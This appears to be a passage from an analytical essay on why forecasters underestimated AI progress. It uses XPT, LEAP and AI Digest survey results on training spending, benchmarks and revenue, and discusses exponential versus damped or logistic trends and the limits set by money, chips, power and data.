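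The team did make a different mistake by counting from 2020, although another team noted that the figure of 44 dated from May 2019. Counting from May 2019 to the end of 2024 gives about 5.6 years instead of four, and raises the totals to roughly 900 and 23,000. The wrong starting date therefore made even the most careful extrapolation in the rationales too low by a factor of more than two.

A second team took the trend to be a doubling every 16 months, and most of its members apparently projected that pace forward. According to Hadshar, forecasters who extrapolated current growth ended up above the median, while those at or below the median assumed that growth would slow. At least some people in the discussion had therefore seen the exponential projection, and those who forecast lower values could see that they were departing from it.

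Forecasters calculated the spending trend too. An influential 2018 analysis by OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.6 months. One team worked out that, to be on trend in 2021, the largest experiment would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, and observed that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team understood what the exponential implied, but rejected the trend because GPT-3 appeared to fall short of it by a factor of at least 40. Later analysis with more data found a slower doubling time of around six months, so the team was right that the 2018 rate had not held, but wrong to infer that growth had nearly stopped.

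Several forecasters estimated spending with a method that comes closer to exponential growth bias than anything else in the rationales. One team explained that its lower estimates, including its median, came from applying "a modest multiplier" to present costs. Its higher estimates, like Cotra's, were based on company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects. A multiplier chosen because it seems large enough works like α in the Wagenaar–Sagaria model, raising the answer by the same factor whatever the growth rate or the number of years. Multiplying $10 million by 30 may seem like a large increase, but over 28 years it amounts to growth of about 13% a year. The team did not explain how it chose its multiplier, so a member might instead have chosen it after thinking about limits.

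### Reasons for expecting growth to slow

Many of the low forecasts came with reasons, and some were better than others.

One team wrote that a 44-fold rate of efficiency improvement is very hard to sustain and that "such levels usually revert to the mean". This is a weak form of deliberate damping. The team did not say what mean progress would return to. Calling 44-fold a rate also makes the improvement sound more extreme than it was, since it took seven years. The team added that the technology was at an early stage, so continued fast progress was plausible.

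Forecasters also gave specific reasons why efficiency might improve slowly. Researchers were concentrating on very large models and might care more about accuracy than about saving computation. Learning to classify images might also require some minimum amount of computation. One team noticed that nobody had submitted entries to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard, which suggested that few people were still working on the problem. That is a good reason to expect slow progress on the question's narrow measure, whatever happens to AI in general.

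One team argued that the 2018 trend in spending had to break because, if it continued, the largest experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. That conclusion is sound, but it does not explain a forecast of $300 million for 2050. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, according to the passage of Cotra's report that Hadshar quotes. Spending could double about nine more times after $300 million before reaching a limit in the hundreds of billions, so something else would have had to stop the growth much earlier.

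A shortage of data was one possible limit on growth. In early 2022, DeepMind published results from a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that models would become smaller and use less compute, and expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. It was reasonable to infer that models would shrink, but it doesn't follow that they would use less compute unless text is about to run out, since a smaller model trained on more data can use just as much. A forecaster on another team doubted that a shortage of text would limit growth for long, because other data, such as video, could still expand.

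Several teams expected cheaper hardware, pre-trained models and better algorithms to offset the cost of larger models by letting developers do more for the same money. One team thought spending might level off or decline after 2030. But cheaper computing can also encourage developers to buy more of it, and spending on training grew throughout the 2010s while hardware was improving. The median superforecaster also expected computing per dollar to improve by only 18% a year, too little to offset the several-fold growth in demand for compute.

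A team also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google in 2022 as a reason for caution, and Cotra lowered her probability of a $1 billion training run by 2025 because of the same economic downturn. A year later, in the essay on forecasters' surprise, she thought such a run would probably happen by 2025. A temporary downturn justifies lower forecasts for 2024 more than for 2050.

Another argument for a low forecast depends on the question's wording, which covers single experiments rather than total spending. If developers built AI systems from separately trained parts, or improved one model continuously, total spending could rise a great deal while each experiment stayed small. A forecaster who believed this could give a low number without expecting AI progress to slow.

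### Forecasts built on outdated facts

Some participants underestimated how much training already cost. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years, with AlphaZero and Google's PaLM in the same range. By then OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4. Cottier later estimated its cost at $43 million, and Hadshar also cites an Epoch AI estimate of $50 million for August 2022. The forecasters can't be blamed for not knowing this, because OpenAI had not released the model and it was unclear in October how much the company was spending on it.

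They might have allowed for it, though, because the question covered unreleased models and Cotra's report had suggested that the largest unreleased runs were already two to eight times as big as the largest published one. Hadshar found that XPT forecasters did not draw attention to this. The commenter who had read the XPT report pointed out that it listed secrecy as a reason for lower forecasts, even though the question did not require experiments to be public.

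A wrong starting cost explains only a small part of the shortfall. If the forecasters had applied the same multipliers to $50 million instead of $10 million, their 2050 forecast would have been $1.5 billion instead of $300 million, still far below the roughly $200 billion that 34% annual growth from $50 million would give. The belief that costs were flat mattered more than the $10 million figure itself. Someone who thinks a quantity has been flat for years will see even slow growth as a break from the trend. That person can have a very low β against the true trend without having misjudged any exponential, because they didn't know the quantity was growing exponentially.

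The clearest factual errors were in the forecasts for the hardware question. In one team, five of eight forecasters relied on faulty data, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article that the question had referred them to. As a result, many predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. The team concluded that the difference in sources fully explained why its members' forecasts for 2024 varied so widely, and that the team's forecast was faulty for every date. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of computing per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

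Bad data need not distort a growth rate, because an error that affects two forecasts equally cancels out of the rate. The hardware growth rate was less extreme than the spending growth rate. One team described the past trend as a tenfold improvement in price-performance every decade, and the superforecasters' median has a β of about 0.73 relative to that trend. Another team mentioned the older trend of a tenfold improvement every four years as a possibility, and relative to that trend β is about 0.29. Cotra forecast faster progress, with a halving every 2.5 years. Some of the gap arises because the superforecasters had to predict the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for gains specific to machine learning.

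### Spending since the tournament

If GPT-4 cost $50 million, the cost of the largest experiment had passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 by two months before the tournament closed. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million. If so, spending also reached the experts' 2024 median about a year early.

AI companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so comparisons for later years rely on estimated growth rates. At 34% a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, a $50 million run in August 2022 leads to a $100 million run around the end of 2024, six years before the superforecasters expected it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 paper by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, spending would have passed $100 million around the middle of 2023 and $300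 million, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050, in the late summer of 2024. These projections could be wrong by a year or more, but no plausible error would close the 26-year gap between the $300 million projection and the median forecast.

Actual spending was far higher than forecast, so data limits, falling costs and cautious investors did not restrain it nearly as much as the forecasters expected. This makes their reasons look weaker, but it doesn't show that they compounded growth incorrectly.

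### Team summaries and individual forecasters

The team rationales do not record how each member reached a number, so we can't tell how much of the spending error came from each source. A forecaster may have chosen a number by feel and found an argument afterwards, or agreed with a teammate's written argument. Perhaps only one team member calculated the factors of 8.7 and 222. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one former participant recalled that most other people's notes took effort to read.

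The samples were also small, particularly for experts. Between 14 and 19 experts answered the questions that Hadshar compared with Epoch AI's assumptions. Only five to seven of them specialised in AI, and about a third specialised in neither AI nor general existential risk. The experts' low spending forecasts are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers as a profession expected in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute has released the individual forecasts in anonymous form, and these could provide better evidence. According to the institute's *xpt-lib*, the data include every percentile each person gave and the stage of the tournament at which they gave it. Anyone could calculate each forecaster's growth rate, count how many forecasters added a constant number of dollars a year, and check whether the experts who lowered their forecasts did so after joining a team. The files listed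 there do not include written reasons, so a straight line in one person's forecasts would still have two possible explanations.

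## How the forecasts compared with what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had done so by more.

### Four AI results

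Three of the questions asked how well AI would score on a benchmark: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

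| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every question, but they gave none of these results more than a 50% chance. The four misses are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models raised all of these scores. A person who misjudged how fast the models would improve was likely to miss on every question.

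Exponential growth bias could have lowered the three benchmark forecasts, because adding the same number of points each year gives too low a forecast while yearly gains are still increasing. Both groups made their worst forecast on the Olympiad question, which had the least to do with compounding because a gold medal is an event rather than a growing quantity. A forecaster has to judge which abilities a gold medal requires and when AI will have them. Someone might do this by projecting an underlying trend, and project it badly, but the 2.3% forecast could just as easily have come from a belief that language models could not write proofs.

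### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

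The carbon capture forecast is hard to reconcile with a habit of linear extrapolation. If the machines were removing about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, the superforecasters expected a 32-fold rise in little more than two years, or a doubling every five months. They may have been counting plants that companies had announced, but they were still willing to forecast very rapid growth when they thought they had grounds for it.

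On all six of these questions, superforecasters expected less change than experts did. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. General caution about predicting large changes would produce this pattern even if superforecasters had no special difficulty with exponentials. The pattern may also help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

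### Simple extrapolation

Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. They also failed to beat one that predicted no change, so the first result does not by itself support extrapolating AI trends. Predicting no change means a perceived-growth exponent (β) of zero.

Both algorithms did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Being able to work out compound growth hardly matters on such questions. The result is a fair criticism of forecasters who overthink slow-moving subjects, but it is little evidence about how to forecast something that grows fivefold a year.

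The forecasters were skilled. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The median of many participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly another standard deviation. Even these combined forecasts did not clearly beat trend extrapolation, though there was weak evidence that they beat the assumption of no change.

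### Earlier contests

In mid-2021, before the XPT began, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they greatly underestimated it, and the forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were also too low.

Accounts differ on who was furthest off. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. The two accounts may be comparing different groups of experts,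 so the contests are better evidence that the groups made the same error than that any one group was the worst.

Ignorance of the pace of progress is a less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' second miss than for their first. After the first contest, anyone following the results knew that benchmark scores could rise much faster than forecasters expected. However, someone who knew about that one surprise could still reasonably have expected progress to return to normal.

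Metaculus also provides some of the best evidence against a general failure to grasp exponentials. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis of AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, in measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Compute is the standard example of exponential growth in AI, so forecasters who couldn't grasp exponentials should have underestimated it too.

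### Mathematics and coding in LEAP

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and some already look far too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of them with what happened over 18 months. Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

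One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. According to Todd, AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so it passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

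Some of this error probably came from forecasters deliberately lowering their estimates to allow for a plateau. In the same set of surveys, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI progress would have levelled off by 2030, close to where it stood in 2025. If a forecaster believes this and expects FrontierMath scores to be lower in that case than in any other, their median forecast is only the 31st percentile of the scores they expect if progress continues. Their median can therefore be low even if they compound growth correctly.

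Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, passed the forecasts even sooner. LEAP asked about the test's hardest section between 20 November and 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

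These percentages are based on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the institute's post. The experts' 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, GPT-5.2's 33% to five and Todd's 53% to eight. The reader added that the best models had each solved one problem when the survey began. Between them, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had combined. The forecasts were still too low, but with so few problems, the jump from 7% to 33% overstates how much AI had improved.

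LEAP's own pages only partly support Todd's ranking. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, but that the two groups largely agreed. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected a slightly longer time horizon by the end of the year than the median expert did. The differences between the two groups look small compared with how far either group's forecasts were from the results.

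### A famous problem and a wrong baseline

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems, until about 2054. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven.

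Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. That belief about what mathematics requires turned out to be wrong, but practice with doubling times would not have corrected it. The researchers in the 2024 survey had all published at leading AI conferences, so lack of technical knowledge is not a complete explanation either.

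LEAP's question about AI at work shows how a bad starting figure, and not only a failure to appreciate fast growth, can make a forecast too low. Todd reports that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the real figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues note that LEAP had shown its panellists a baseline of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early version of a paper. The paper's later version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

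People who forecast 4% had seen a baseline of 2%, so they expected AI's share of work to double. If the newer baseline is right and the 5.7% is comparable with it, the share actually rose by about 39%. In that case, they overestimated the growth even though their forecast of 4% was below 5.7%.

### Revenue

Revenue is a better test of exponential growth bias than benchmarks or famous problems because it compounds. Epoch AI found that simple exponential curves fitted the past revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic very closely. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the two companies to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, but that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* gives a similar total, with OpenAI above $40 billion and Anthropic reportedly at $65 billion by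 the end of July.

The superforecasters' forecast was too low, but they don't seem to have assumed linear growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about $30 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025, up from about $6 billion a year earlier. Linear growth would add another $24 billion, for a total of $54 billion at the end of 2026. If the superforecasters made their $90 billion forecast around the start of 2026, they expected revenue to triple that year.

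A forecaster could compound correctly and still predict too little growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and Epoch AI had found weak evidence that its growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate would continue would have predicted $28 billion by the end of July 2026, less than half of what the company reportedly reached.

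Revenue grew even faster than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most other measures advanced more slowly than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. Todd's median revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also have been too high.

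### Todd's account of his own misses

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. When he revisited the article, he found that about three of its informal projections were on track and three or four were too slow. For the formal LEAP forecasts he discusses, three results fell within his range of uncertainty and two were far above it.

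Todd gives two main reasons for his forecast errors. First, in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or AI would return to its older pace, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Second, he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. The first was deliberate trend damping, since he had seen the faster trend but discounted it because it was new.

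His other reason is much closer to exponential growth bias. He had treated an early rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, without fully appreciating that it represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. (In log-odds, the equivalent rise is from 10% to about 18%.) Someone who makes this mistake sees a gain of only two points and concludes that there has been little progress.

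Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His account is useful because forecasters rarely explain their errors in enough detail to distinguish damping from bad arithmetic. However, it is a recollection, and he doesn't say how much each mistake contributed. Still, it shows that one person can make both mistakes at once, and that someone who expects AGI early can still misread a curve.

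### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

If late AGI dates and low forecasts of AI progress have the same cause, people who expect AGI sooner should forecast AI progress more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that comes close to testing this, in which the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

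The table compares their median forecasts with the results on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The last column shows the forecast gain divided by the actual gain, both measured in log-odds, so 1 means they got the pace right.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.4 |
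| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

As a group, these forecasters were reasonably accurate. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which covers machine learning research problems, they forecast a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some of them did not extrapolate from past scores, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that could suggest an ability to launch cyberattacks.

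The forecasts erred in both directions. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, which suggests they had extended a trend without checking for a limit. The FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on when people answered. Before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast was around 30% too low. After the announcement, it was around 10% too high. This shift is what one would expect if many of the earlier forecasts were based on little information.

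Even this group badly underestimated revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated baseline made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.4, and underestimating growth made it too low by another factor of 1.4, so each accounts for about half of the error. Respondents were also overconfident. Of those who gave an 80% range for revenue, only 58% gave one that included the result.

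Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group. The difference was not significant, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

Nearly everyone in the survey expected such machines by 2040, so this comparison doesn't show how someone with a date of 2080 would have done. It does show that people's AGI dates don't always correspond to their benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. One of their main disagreements is over how much can be inferred about AGI from benchmark progress, so Erdil could forecast benchmarks perfectly and still expect AGI to take decades.

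### From an error to its cause

A forecast that was too low does not show how the forecaster reached it. In the AI Digest's revenue question, the median forecast was $16 billion, but revenue rose from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion in a year, or about 13.9% a month. Three people could have made entirely different mistakes and all forecast close to $16 billion.

| What the forecaster does | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Forecast |
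|---|---|---|
| Knows the monthly growth rate but adds the first month's gain twelve times | 6.4 + 12 × 0.89 | $17 billion |
| Compounds correctly but expects growth to slow to 2.5-fold a year | 6.4 × 2.5 | $16 billion |
| Compounds correctly at 3.4-fold a year from the outdated figure | 4.7 × 3.4 | $16 billion |

All three people would receive about the same score, but only the person in the top row has exponential growth bias. The person in the middle row made a judgement that may have been sensible at the time, and the person in the bottom row relied on an outdated number.

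Readers could tell them apart by their written reasons, but these are often vague. Of the 33 explanations that respondents gave for their revenue forecasts, 22 did not make clear whether the writer meant annualised or full-year revenue. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute found that panellists who agreed on the likely effects of AI often had very different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to increase revenue enormously.

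A poor record on AI questions is still a reason to trust a forecaster's next short-term AI forecast less, or to adjust it upwards. It is a much less certain reason to adjust the date they forecast for AGI. The XPT offers the most direct evidence on long-run views, although it concerns existential risk more than AGI dates. Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not consistently hold any particular view of those risks.

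The XPT scored only 38 questions, many of them about subjects other than AI, so it could easily have missed a modest link. More of its questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to use the 2030 results to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different long-run views from those who don't.

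## When it is reasonable to expect a trend to slow

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so anyone who predicts that an exponential trend will slow will eventually be right, but they can be wrong by many years about when. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs some idea of its timing, which past data alone rarely provide.

### Exponential and logistic growth

The simplest model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, which has an S shape:

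L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the midpoint, when the quantity L reaches half its ceiling and gains the most per year. At any time the growth rate is r(1 − L/K), so a quantity at 10% of its ceiling grows at 90% of its initial rate, and one at half its ceiling grows at 50% of its initial rate.

In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and roughly double in the first year.

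| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

For the first four years, the first two columns are too close to tell apart with real data. The exponential becomes twice as large as the logistic curve only when the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so one new measurement could not reveal a ceiling before that midpoint. A series of measurements might, because the growth rate starts to fall earlier.

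The height of the ceiling affects the date of a slowdown less than people might expect. Raising the ceiling on time horizons tenfold delays the midpoint by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. A forecaster who estimated the ceiling ten times too low would therefore expect the slowdown about a year early.

METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit for its time horizons because it has seen no sign of their growth slowing. Small differences between measurements can also lead to very different estimates of the ceiling when the data cover only the early part of the curve. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling.

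Some researchers have fitted logistic curves to AI anyway. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of AI technology, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They concluded that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024 and would decline around 2035–2040 without a fundamental innovation. Their data ended before that 2024 peak, so they had no observations of the current wave slowing. Their counts of systems and, as a check, papers could also level off while the best systems kept improving.

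### Damping in ordinary data

Statisticians have a practical reason to damp trends: it often makes forecasts more accurate. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie published a method that shrinks the projected trend by a constant factor, φ, in each period. If a series stands at y and is rising by b per period, the forecast for h periods ahead is:

y + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

They tested damping on data from the first M-competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had compared forecasting methods on 1,001 real series. It helped most at longer horizons. The method also did well in the M3 competition, which used 3,003 series, and became a standard benchmark for new methods.

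Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers proposed in 2013 that people damp trends because they have adapted to the trends they usually meet, which tend to weaken. In their experiments, people who extended a series by eye made steep trends too shallow but made some shallow trends too steep. If people had simply stayed too close to the last value, they would have made every trend too shallow.

This is a good reason to damp trends by default, but a default that suits the average series can fail badly on an unusual one, and few business or economic series grow fivefold a year. The M-competitions also tested yearly forecasts only up to six years ahead. Gardner and McKenzie's formula damps a straight line, so anyone applying it to exponential growth needs to take logarithms first. Otherwise the forecast will fall below even a linear one.

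When applied to logarithms, the method limits all future growth to the equivalent of φ/(1 − φ) years of growth at the current rate. If φ is 0.9 a year, training compute that now grows fivefold a year would grow about 380-fold in five years instead of 3,125-fold.

The XPT superforecasters damped much more heavily. They expected spending on the largest experiment to rise from $10 million in 2022 to $300 million in 2050. At the historical rate, that rise would take about three years instead of 28. Their forecast corresponds to a φ of 0.75. Forecasters who use the method rarely set φ below 0.8, because smaller values damp the trend very strongly. The research therefore supports some damping of AI trends, but not this much over so long a period.

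### Technologies that kept improving

Technology costs have been more regular than most economic series. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and tested how well several rules predicted later costs from earlier data. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An exponential decline over time was almost as accurate. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cited this work as a reason to model AI progress quantitatively, but cautioned that it is not always easy to find the right measure of progress or what drives it.

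Farmer and François Lafond took this further in 2016, using cost data for 53 technologies. They modeled each cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost keeps falling at its average past rate but random shocks shift it permanently. The central forecast does not slow, and the range around it widens with each year ahead. For a technology with a long record, this seems a better starting point than automatically assuming that progress will slow.

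Technologies with long cost records are mostly ones that succeeded, so studies of them may make steady improvement look more common than it is. These studies are also better evidence of how much computing a dollar will buy than of how much companies will spend.

Forecasters of solar power kept expecting a slowdown that didn't come. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth up to 2016 was about 40%, so the projection's perceived-growth exponent (β) was about a third. The agency based its figures on government policies and presented them as scenarios, which partly excuses the first miss. But for years its new editions kept showing yearly installations levelling off, even though installations had kept rising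 since the previous edition.

### Growth that stopped early

Forecasters made the opposite mistake during the pandemic. John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner collected examples in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). One model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of the US state of Georgia reopening its economy, but the state recorded 896. The forecast was too high by a factor of 26, or nearly five doublings.

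The infection and solar forecasts both went wrong because they treated people's behaviour as fixed. Infections spread through contact, and people can reduce contact without a government order. A model that assumes they will return to normal as soon as the rules change can calculate compound growth correctly and still give an absurd answer. The solar projections left out how cheaper panels would attract more buyers, which made further cost reductions possible.

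People could also respond to AI by deliberately slowing it down. Forecasts of fast progress often set this possibility aside. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" when they give their dates, though they call for such a slowdown.

### What could run out

AI developers need money, chips, electricity, data and research effort. A shortage of any of these could slow progress, but at different times.

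The most obvious limit is money. Cotra's 2020 model capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would be about $300 billion for the United States today. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest run would cost over $1 billion by 2027. From there, spending would reach $300 billion in about four and a half years if it grew 3.5-fold a year, or six and a half years at their slower rate of 2.4-fold. Growth in spending would therefore have to slow by about 2031 to 2033, or earlier if investors lost confidence. Later cost estimates showed that those who expected money to run short in 2022 were much too early.

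The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold and those runs get 1.4 times longer. The share of the world's AI chips that the largest run uses must rise by a factor of 5 / (2.5 × 1.4), or about 1.4, every year. If the share were 2% now, it would reach 100% in 11 years, or in under six if runs stopped getting longer. No developer could buy every chip, so growth in training compute would have to slow before then unless chip supply grew faster.

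Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University made a similar argument in January 2022. They wrote that the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together would end the very fast compute growth OpenAI had reported in 2018, probably within a few years. They were right that this rate could not last, but growth slowed only to about fivefold a year. A forecaster who read their paper as a reason to expect little further growth would have been badly wrong.

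Electricity may become the tightest limit on growth in training compute. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Power was the most restrictive of the constraints they examined. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach that size around the end of 2028. Growth would then have to slow before 2030 unless developers found more power than the researchers expected. The 2028 date assumes that GPT-4 was on the trend when it came out, and would be later if GPT-4 was ahead of it.

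In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and other Epoch AI researchers estimated that the largest language models would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised their estimate, predicting that models would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Models kept improving past the first date, partly because developers generated training data with AI and made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. The text may well have become scarce, but a shortage of one kind of data does not necessarily stop progress.

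It is hardest to predict when a shortage of research effort will slow progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI also become harder to find, the number of researchers must keep growing just to maintain the pace, and it can't grow tenfold every few years. Some XPT teams expected gains in algorithmic efficiency to slow for similar reasons, but later estimates of those gains were higher than the trend the teams had seen. AI systems may also do some of the research, which could make research effort plentiful when it was expected to run short.

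People who predicted limits on these inputs in 2022 were often right that the existing trends could not continue unchanged. They were less accurate about dates, and they underestimated how readily developers would substitute one input for another. This is a reason to discount any single predicted shortage, though substitution becomes harder if several inputs run short together. Money, chips and power could all become harder to get between about 2028 and 2033.

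### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

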